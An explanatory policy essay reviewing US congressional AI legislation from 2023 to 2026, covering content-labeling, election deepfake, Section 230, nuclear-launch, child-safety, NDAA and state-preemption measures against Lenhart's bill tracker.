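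In the *Advisory for AI-Generated Content Act* (S.2765, 2023), Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, proposed watermarking AI-generated material under standards that the FTC would write within 180 days. The bill does not define artificial intelligence, and Lenhart wondered whether it could cover any automated processing, even a camera's lighting adjustment. It also defines "AI-generated material" as technology that can produce content, which describes the tool rather than its output.

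S.2765 would require a watermark on material that impersonates someone, that its producer presents as original work, such as a song or a news report, or that meets any criteria the FTC later adds. A company selling AI-written songs as its own would need the watermark even if the songs imitated nobody. The bill is therefore broader than Lenhart's summary, which describes it as centering on impersonation.

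In her January 2024 review, Lenhart counted six proposals that would mandate some form of disclosure for AI-generated content. She did not list all six, but there are five fairly clear candidates: S.2691, H.R.3831, S.2765, and Clarke's separate bills on deepfakes and political advertisements. The sixth may be the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which also called for watermarks, or Lenhart may have counted the House and Senate versions of the political advertising bill separately. She treated the POST ID Act (S.3003) as a different approach. It would let the Postal Service verify people's identities for businesses and issue them security keys, so that people could prove who they were without anyone having to detect a fake.

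Lenhart also wrote that most of the proposals recognized a need to place duties on developers, hardware makers, users and the platforms that spread content. The labeling bills in her tracker are narrower. S.2691 would have given platforms technical guidelines for spotting AI content but no obligation to label it, and neither H.R.3831 nor S.2765 mentions platforms.

### The 2026 version

None of the labeling bills got out of committee. The legislative database LegiScan lists no action on S.2691, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. The last action it lists for H.R.3831 is a subcommittee referral in June 2023.

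Schatz tried again on 24 June 2026, with John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. U.S. Congress' *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) fixes several of the earlier problems. It places the labeling duty on the "provider" of an AI system. Providers would also have to ensure that a detection tool for their content is available, and large platforms would have to label any content that arrives with a machine-readable disclosure. A platform counts as large if it has at least 10 million monthly US users or more than $1.5 billion in annual revenue.

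Civil penalties replace the contract chain. They apply to people who falsify or remove disclosures under certain conditions, such as an intent to deceive or a financial motive. Damages run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court could triple them for repeat offenders. This restores part of Clarke's idea without the criminal charge. Platforms would still have nothing to display when a picture came from a tool that never added a disclosure.

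The new bill also drops text from its labeling requirement. It defines digital content as images, video and audio, requires chatbots to identify themselves as chatbots, and leaves written material to a working group's recommendations. The head of the Authors Guild seems to have missed the change. An AI-written novel would not need a label under the bill, but in Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026), the Guild's head praises it because readers deserve to know whether a machine wrote what they are reading.

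U.S. Congress lists Schatz's bill as S.4915, referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. On the day he introduced it, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, proposed a more cautious approach. Her bill would have NIST study when disclosure is useful, according to her office's *Lofgren Introduces Legislation Aimed at Improving AI Labeling Practices* (2026), and she warned against "one-size-fits-all labels".

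### One fake recording under three election bills

Members concerned about elections disagreed over whether to require disclosure of AI in political advertising or ban deceptive uses of it. Clarke and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, chose disclosure in the REAL Political Advertisements Act (H.R.3044, S.1596), which Lenhart described as a narrowly tailored version of Clarke's deepfake bill. Because the act amends election law, it went to the House committee that handles elections. It leaves out a great deal of unpaid political content.

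Klobuchar then joined Josh Hawley and others in proposing a ban, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S.2770). In the House, Adriano Espaillat, a New York Democrat, proposed the Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act (H.R.4611), which would ban only fake voices.

A political committee could buy time on a local radio station three weeks before a general election and run an ad in which a Senate candidate's cloned voice promises to abolish Medicare, knowing that she never said it.

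U.S. Congress' *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023) would apparently not apply to a radio spot, because it requires a disclaimer only when a communication contains an AI-generated "image or video footage". Yet the bill also requires the disclaimer in an audio advertisement to be spoken clearly and last at least three seconds, so the sponsors may well have meant to cover sound.

S.2770, the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), would prohibit knowingly distributing images, audio or video that would mislead a reasonable person about what a federal candidate said or did, if the purpose is to influence an election or raise money. The candidate could ask a court to stop the distribution and award damages, but would need clear and convincing evidence.

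H.R.4611 would also prohibit the ad, because the committee paid for it, knew the voice was fake, meant to hurt the candidate and ran it within 90 days of a general election. The window before a primary is 60 days. Violators could face up to two years in prison, though the bill exempts stations paid to carry the recording. U.S. Congress' *Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act* (2023) also excludes any recording with a clear disclaimer that the candidate did not speak the words, so a campaign could comply by adding one. Lenhart's entry describes the bill as a ban and does not mention this exclusion.

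Small changes to the recording would change the result:

| Version of the recording | H.R.3044 | S.2770 | H.R.4611 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid radio spot, no disclaimer | Does not apply | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Same spot with a clear disclaimer | Does not apply | Probably allowed, if it no longer misleads | Allowed |
| Volunteer posts the audio online for free | Does not apply | Prohibited | Does not apply |
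| Paid video that adds AI-generated footage | Disclaimer required | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Clear parody, audio only | Does not apply | Allowed | Allowed |

Of the three bills, only S.2770 covers the volunteer's post. That post is the best case for comparing them, because a fake can spread widely without anyone buying an advertisement. None of the three covers a fake written statement, a limit Lenhart pointed out in S.2770.

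### The free-speech objection

The Senate Rules Committee approved S.2770 and two other election bills on 15 May 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024). On 31 July, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass S.2770 by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, objected. She argued that the bill was too broad, would reach commonly used editing programs, and would discourage protected speech through its vague terms, according to the Congressional Record.

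Klobuchar answered that lawyers from both parties had drafted the bill narrowly, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. She pointed to Hawley's support and to laws on election deepfakes in 18 states, including Texas and Florida. She then asked the Senate to pass a milder bill, S.3875, which would require disclaimers on advertisements substantially generated by AI but not on those with only cosmetic edits. She said the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. Fischer blocked that bill too, objecting that it would place a new burden on political speech.

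Fischer overstated the ban when she said it prohibited advertisements that include AI-generated audio or visuals, because it covers only materially deceptive ones. Her point about editing programs is stronger. Lenhart had noticed that S.2770 covers AI that "merges, combines, replaces, or superimposes" content, which she thought was hard to distinguish from advanced editing. The committee rewrote the bill's description of AI but kept those words. A campaign that used AI software to splice two real clips would have to guess whether a court would find the result fundamentally misleading.

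Klobuchar was also too confident about the courts, at least on bans. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content, in a suit by the creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris. Klobuchar had cited that video in her speech as one that needed a disclaimer rather than a ban. California's law required labels even on parody, which S.2770 exempts, so courts would not necessarily have blocked the federal bill.

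All these election bills lapsed in January 2025. Klobuchar reintroduced the ban as S.1213 on 31 March 2025. An unofficial bill page, wtfvote.us' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, lists only the bill's referral to the Rules Committee.

### Taking away a legal defense

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's two-paragraph bill, S.1993, would have removed Section 230's liability shield for online services in cases about generative AI, so that injured people could sue. Their main example was deepfakes of real people, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023).

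Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a patient that a local surgeon was convicted of fraud. If the surgeon sues, the company might argue that Section 230 protects it. S.1993 would remove that defense without creating a new offense, so the surgeon would still have to prove defamation.

It keeps one part of Section 230, subsection (c)(2)(A), which protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. A company sued for blocking a prompt could still rely on that protection.

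U.S. Congress' *S. 1993* (2023) would remove immunity whenever the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. It defines generative AI as a system capable of generating new material from prompts or other data. In the *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023), organizations including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the R Street Institute argued that this definition could include autocomplete and AI moderation tools. They also said that the maker of an AI tool could be sued if a musician used it to sing libelous lyrics that the musician had written.

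The letter also warned that S.1993 would let states enforce laws that Section 230 would otherwise block, where a service's use of generative AI was involved. One example was a 2023 Texas bill that would have made online services liable for letting residents see information about obtaining abortion pills.

The bill's text does not easily support the letter's broadest claim, that a platform could become liable for every user's post just by offering an AI tool. If a user types a libel without help, hosting it does not obviously involve the site's separate chatbot. But the bill doesn't require AI to have contributed anything unlawful, so liability is much more arguable for a post that AI had recommended, or checked and approved. The exception for good-faith removal would help less than it seems to, because courts usually dismiss moderation lawsuits early under a different part of Section 230.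 A company that had to prove its good faith might first have to go through an expensive exchange of evidence.

The sponsors could have avoided much of this by removing immunity only for material a service's own AI created. The letter notes that Section 230's authors already believed the law does not protect such output. On that view, S.1993 would have changed little for stand-alone chatbots but a lot for social networks that use AI internally.

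Hawley asked for unanimous consent to pass the bill on 13 December 2023, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended. Hawley and Dick Durbin took a more direct route in September 2025, when they introduced a product liability bill that would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems.

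### Nuclear weapons and children

Lenhart's January 2024 review gives the ban on election deepfakes in S.2770 and a ban on autonomous nuclear launch as two examples of bright lines. H.R.2894 and S.1394, from Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Edward Markey, would prohibit federal spending on using an autonomous weapon to launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". The nuclear ban fits the term "bright line" better, since S.2770 depends on intent and has several exceptions.

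The Defense Department had already committed in 2022 to keeping a human involved in any such decision. The bill would have made that policy law, so that a later administration could not drop it without Congress. The bill lapsed, but the defense act for fiscal 2025, enacted in December 2024, adopted part of the idea. The act states as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders, but unlike the bill, it does not cut off funding.

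Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, proposed the AI Shield for Kids Act (S.1626) to bar companies from offering anyone under 18 "any artificial intelligence feature" in a product without a parent's consent. The tracker lists the bill under product design and bright lines, but a rule that a parent can waive is a consent requirement. Taken literally, "any artificial intelligence feature" could cover a photo filter or a spelling checker as well as a chatbot, so parents might get so many requests that they would approve them without reading.

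S.1626 did not become law, but later sponsors applied the idea specifically to chatbots. Cruz and Schatz's bill would give parents control over how children use them, according to Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*. On 23 June 2026 Curtis and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would add mandatory design safeguards to parental settings (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal had gone further in October 2025 with the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors even with a parent's consent.

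### The deepfake bill that became law

Congress passed one major law on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Cruz and Klobuchar had introduced it in June 2024, eight months after the tracker's public copy ends. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not act before the 118th Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and the House approved it in April, 409 to 2.

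The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and the FTC enforces this requirement. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for these requests.

Unlike the labeling bills, the act places no duty, such as watermarking, on the companies that build image generators. A platform has to act only after a victim complains. The act does not give victims a new right to sue, as S.2770 would have done for candidates, or repeal any part of Section 230. It also does not change whether the fake radio spot about Medicare is lawful.

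The TAKE IT DOWN Act's narrow subject probably helped it pass. Fischer objected that S.2770 would restrict political speech, which American courts protect more strongly than almost any other kind, but few members wanted to defend sexual images published without consent. Civil liberties groups still warned that people could misuse the 48-hour rule to get lawful material removed, because a platform rushing to meet the deadline may delete material before checking it.

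## What Lenhart said about momentum in Congress, and what followed

Lenhart told Hendrix in February 2023 that to pass, a technology bill needs finished text, committed sponsors, support from party leaders and the White House, and a "catalyzing event" that gets the public's attention. These had never all been present at once. When the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data broke in 2018, Congress had no privacy bill that members had already discussed and refined. In April 2023 Lenhart suggested that the sudden spread of generative AI might be a catalyzing event, and this time Congress already had bills.

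### Near-term and existential risks

In August 2023 Lenhart wrote that the major change from the previous Congress was a distinction between "near-term" and "existential" risks. Earlier bills dealt with market power, privacy, discrimination and misleading content. ChatGPT had also made members think about more speculative dangers. Her example was artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) escaping from a data center. She called the response so far "a scattered approach". Members wanted to study some dangers and ban a few uses, such as letting an autonomous weapon launch nuclear missiles.

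"Scattered" was fair, but the tracker contains less about existential risk than she implied in her summary. She wrote that the bills on commissions and reports seemed partly aimed at addressing long-term threats. Of the six bills under that heading, only the two from Markey and Budd on biosecurity and public health are mainly about catastrophe. One of the other four, Michael Bennet's ASSESS AI Act (S.1356), would have created a task force on how the government's own use of AI affects privacy and civil rights. No bill in the public copy directly addresses AI that escapes human control.

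Some companies denied that AI posed an existential risk. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, said at a briefing held by Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer that AI did not threaten humanity's existence and that the country did not need a licensing system.

Later proposals went further. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill on testing advanced models would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information before deployment. It would also have the department propose options to Congress, including nationalization. Reason, a libertarian magazine, overstates this provision when it objects that the department could itself nationalize a technology it considered too dangerous.

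Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, still favors research. In the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, his office argues that a pause in AI development is unlikely, that companies mostly study short-term harms, and that the government should spend a few million dollars studying the danger of self-aware AI.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI far more capable than people. It would also outlaw systems with the "precursor" traits listed in the bill and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

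The Sanders–Casar bill would draw a much broader bright line than any in Lenhart's tracker, but it has not become law. Congress has found it easier to order studies. The fiscal 2026 defense act, for instance, required the Pentagon to set up a committee to examine artificial general intelligence. Lenhart's 2023 description therefore still fits the laws Congress passes, though no longer every bill members propose.

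### Was Congress starting from scratch?

In January 2024 Lenhart wrote that privacy, competition and social media bills had "struggled for attention while lawmakers 'started from scratch' on AI". Schumer had used the phrase "started from scratch" in a speech in June 2023. He argued that Congress had a long history with subjects like labor and health care but not with AI, and that even experts were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask. He also thought that ordinary hearings, where each member gets five minutes to ask questions, would be too slow.

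Schumer proposed a series of closed-door meetings with experts, the AI Insight Forums. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first of the nine forums, in September 2023. Lenhart said the policy framework Schumer had published beforehand "lacks reference to concrete policies". In comments excerpted in IDDP's *What Washington should be doing to tackle AI risks* (2023), she welcomed his interest but said Congress had been discussing AI's harms "forever", and that not all of his colleagues were as new to the subject as he was.

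Her case depends on how well the older bills would have worked on generative AI. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (H.R. 8152), or ADPPA, would have limited the personal data a company could collect and use. It generally exempted information that was already public, but Lenhart noticed that it still protected "any inference made exclusively from multiple independent sources of publicly available information" if the inference revealed sensitive data about someone. The exemption therefore would not necessarily have let a chatbot developer use everything on the open web.

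If a chatbot combined a woman's forum posts, a charity's donor list and a local news story, and told her employer that she has multiple sclerosis, the bill would protect that conclusion even though every source is public. The protection might not apply if a single web page had revealed the diagnosis, because the bill refers to multiple sources. If the chatbot made the diagnosis up, its company could argue that the answer did not "reveal" anything.

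Section 207 of the ADPPA would also have prohibited companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. Larger companies might have had to assess their algorithms and describe how they would reduce harms to children and harms in areas such as housing, jobs and credit. For example, a large developer whose model ranked rental applicants would have had to consider whether the model disadvantaged disabled applicants.

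The American Choice and Innovation Online Act would have prohibited the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on the platform, when doing so would materially harm competition. Lenhart assumed that it would cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In her example, someone asks Bing's chatbot which video games to play, and Microsoft has trained it to recommend a disproportionate number from Activision Blizzard. She thought a court could find that illegal. She also thought the bill could stop Amazon from slowing its cloud service for a startup that was building a rival AI tool, or from using data about the startup's activity to compete with it.

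The Bing example was slightly premature, because Lenhart published it in June 2023 and Microsoft did not complete its purchase of Activision until that October. Such a case would also be hard to prove. Chatbot answers vary, so a regulator would have to run many prompts to find a pattern, then show that the pattern materially harmed competition rather than just sending a few players to a different game. But the concern is reasonable, because a chatbot may name only two or three games where a search page would show many links.

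These bills support Lenhart's claim that Congress had useful text, but they also support part of Schumer's argument, because neither would have required a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. Lenhart acknowledges in her tracker that no bill from the previous Congress had specific rules for general-purpose AI on disclosing training data or on red teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave. The sponsors of the Senate's later AI plan also mentioned national security, changes to the workforce and doubts about how existing laws apply in its introduction, which thezvi quotes in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*.

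The forums led to a roadmap rather than a bill. Schumer and three colleagues, the Senate AI Working Group, published the *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* in May 2024, less than six months before an election. The four senators wrote that the forums had helped them identify areas of agreement and disagreement. The roadmap left legislation to the committees and their normal procedures, as Roll Call reported, although Schumer had called for a new process nearly a year earlier. It also endorsed a comprehensive federal privacy law, which Lenhart and others had been promoting all along.

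Interest in AI may have drawn some attention away from the older bills, but it is less clear that it caused them to stall. The ADPPA and the competition bills had already failed in 2022, before ChatGPT had much influence on Congress. They failed even though Democrats controlled both chambers and a House committee had approved the ADPPA almost unanimously. California Democrats objected that the ADPPA would override their state's stronger law. In her January 2024 review, Lenhart recalled that she had expected little progress even before the excitement about chatbots began. She also noted that the House committee responsible for privacy had many new members, who had to learn the compromises behind a 144-page bill.

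Lenhart expected little more than hearings on privacy, competition and social media in 2024. Privacy legislation got slightly further. The leaders of the two commerce committees, Cathy McMorris Rodgers in the House and Maria Cantwell in the Senate, negotiated the American Privacy Rights Act, and a House subcommittee approved it in May. A revised draft in June removed the sections on civil rights and algorithm assessments, the parts most like section 207, which left the bill much less relevant to AI. According to Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch* (2024), McMorris Rodgers then canceled the full committee's markup in late June. The bill did not pass, and the competition and platform-transparency bills that Lenhart followed did not reach a floor vote.

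### The defense bill as a way into law

Members of Congress try to attach other proposals to the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). In August 2023 Lenhart wrote that a few technology bills would normally become law this way, but that with an election year approaching the prospects were unclear, "even for the NDAA". Congress, which had passed an NDAA every year for six decades, passed the one for fiscal 2024 that December.

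Lenhart's January 2024 review gives 1 January 2024 as the date the act became law. The correct date is 22 December 2023, when Biden (2023) announced in *Statement from President Joe Biden on H.R. 2670* that he had signed it. The mistake matters mainly to anyone calculating the act's deadlines, many of which run from the date of enactment.

Her review describes three of the act's AI provisions. The strictest is section 1544, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023). The section gave the Defense Department 120 days to develop a process for checking whether the AI it uses complies with a testing framework. If a system fails, the department must report the problem and try to fix it. If the fix doesn't work, it must stop using the system until one does. Lenhart mentioned the check but not the duty to stop, which gives the provision its force.

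Section 1521, in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C ("Cyberspace-Related Matters")* (2023), creates a council to oversee guidance on AI ethics and bias. The council must meet at least twice per fiscal year. Lenhart described its members as undersecretaries of defense, but only four are. Others include the department's chief information officer and the officials who buy equipment for each military service.

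Section 1543 required a prize competition for technology that detects or watermarks AI-generated content. Lenhart presented it as a step toward the standards that labeling bills would need. The competition's stated purpose in the act is narrower, to support "warfighting requirements" and move promising tools into production. The authority to hold the competition expired at the end of 2025.

Section 1524, which Lenhart did not mention, is closer to the labeling bills. It requires a pilot program that uses open industry standards to attach a verifiable record of origin and history to official military photographs and videos. The pilot can run until January 2027 and could show whether such records work across a large public archive.

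The NDAA also includes two proposals found in S.3050, a bill in the tracker. That bill, from Schumer and three other senators, combined four proposals they had earlier offered as amendments to the defense bill. Section 1542 of the final act requires a program that pays people to find flaws in AI models the military is adopting, and section 1545 requires a study of weaknesses in military AI. S.3050 itself never became law, so a search for enacted bills by number would miss both provisions.

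Lenhart hoped the act would push the wider industry to develop standards for assessing risk, and it might do so for companies that sell to the Pentagon. But section 1544 does not require the department to publish its framework or test results, so other buyers cannot simply copy them. None of these provisions gives civilians who use chatbots any new protection.

### Standards, money and the year-end package

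Lenhart expected progress in 2024 to depend on funding. Nearly every bill on her tracker needed NIST to work on standards, which she called "pre-requisites" for real regulation. An auditor can't check a company's tests until someone decides what a good test is. She also warned that authorizing money differs from appropriating it. Congress can pass a law permitting an agency to spend $50 million on AI and then give it nothing.

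Congress provided little funding for AI. The spending law of March 2024 allowed up to $10 million for NIST's new AI Safety Institute but cut the agency's overall budget. Two months later, the Senate roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and development. Bills to give researchers shared computing power and to fund work on AI testing failed to pass.

NIST continued with its existing authority and funding, and in late 2024 it published guidance on identifying AI-generated content. Members of Congress were still writing bills on the subject in 2026. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would allow NIST to set up task forces to support standards for detecting, authenticating and disclosing such content. Another bill, from Rep. Lieu's office, begins with a section on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. Lenhart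 was right that standards would come before mandates, but one year of funding decisions was unlikely to settle the matter.

At the end of 2024, supporters of several AI bills made a last attempt to pass measures such as formal authorization for the institute by attaching them to the defense act or a spending bill, but neither final law included them. On 17 December, House leaders released a spending bill of more than 1,500 pages that contained the TAKE IT DOWN Act. After Elon Musk and President-elect Trump attacked the bill, leaders abandoned it, and Congress passed a much shorter version without the deepfake provisions.

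The timing hurt other bills too. The Commerce Committee approved S.3312 in July, but the version it formally reported, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), is dated 18 December, only sixteen days before the bill lapsed.

The Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University, citing the Brennan Center for Justice, counts more than 150 AI bills in the 118th Congress and says that none became law. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) says that the number of federal AI bills passed "remains low", which implies that a few did. The two probably count differently. A count of stand-alone AI regulation would give zero, while a count of all enacted laws that deal with AI would include the defense acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is consistent with both,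 since it found that as of June 2025 no federal law had set up broad powers to regulate AI and that there were only more targeted provisions.

Lenhart's tracker contains a similar case. She had listed the annual intelligence authorization bill for its AI provisions, and Congress included a version of it in the defense act for fiscal 2024.

### States act, and Congress argues about stopping them

In her January 2024 review, Lenhart wrote that if the next Congress also failed to pass technology legislation, states could require companies to follow recognized standards. If the states all used the same standards, she wrote, companies could avoid an unmanageable patchwork of rules. She added that she was not advocating this approach.

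According to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, states passed one AI-related law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. Colorado's law on high-risk AI, signed in May 2024, came close to what Lenhart had described. It gives companies a possible legal defense if they follow NIST's risk management framework or a comparable one. Colorado later delayed the law. Common standards also solve only part of the problem, because many other state laws cover separate subjects such as deepfakes.

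Companies and many Republicans wanted Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the free-market think tank R Street, reported that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states. R Street argued that conflicting rules would discourage new businesses and investment and make it harder to compete with China. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill. Opponents, including many state attorneys general, replied that Congress would be removing protections without offering any of its own. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

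House leaders then looked for a way to add preemption to the defense bill for fiscal 2026 (the NDAA), but gave up in December 2025 after members of both parties resisted. Lenhart had been right that the NDAA was a route into law, but it works best for provisions that few members strongly oppose. Also in December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to agree.

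The Policy Circle's *What Congress Is Doing on AI and Why It Matters* describes several later proposals for a single national approach. They face the same disagreement that damaged the ADPPA, because members from states with strong laws want a federal law to add to those laws rather than replace them. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* still described federal action as limited in scope.

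That fall, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* said the chance of an AI safety law before the November election might be "remote", even though members of both parties remained interested. Meanwhile, the executive branch had a process for reviewing the most advanced models before wider deployment, similar to the pre-market approval Lenhart had hoped Congress would discuss. Advocacy groups asked the government to disclose how the process worked, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework.
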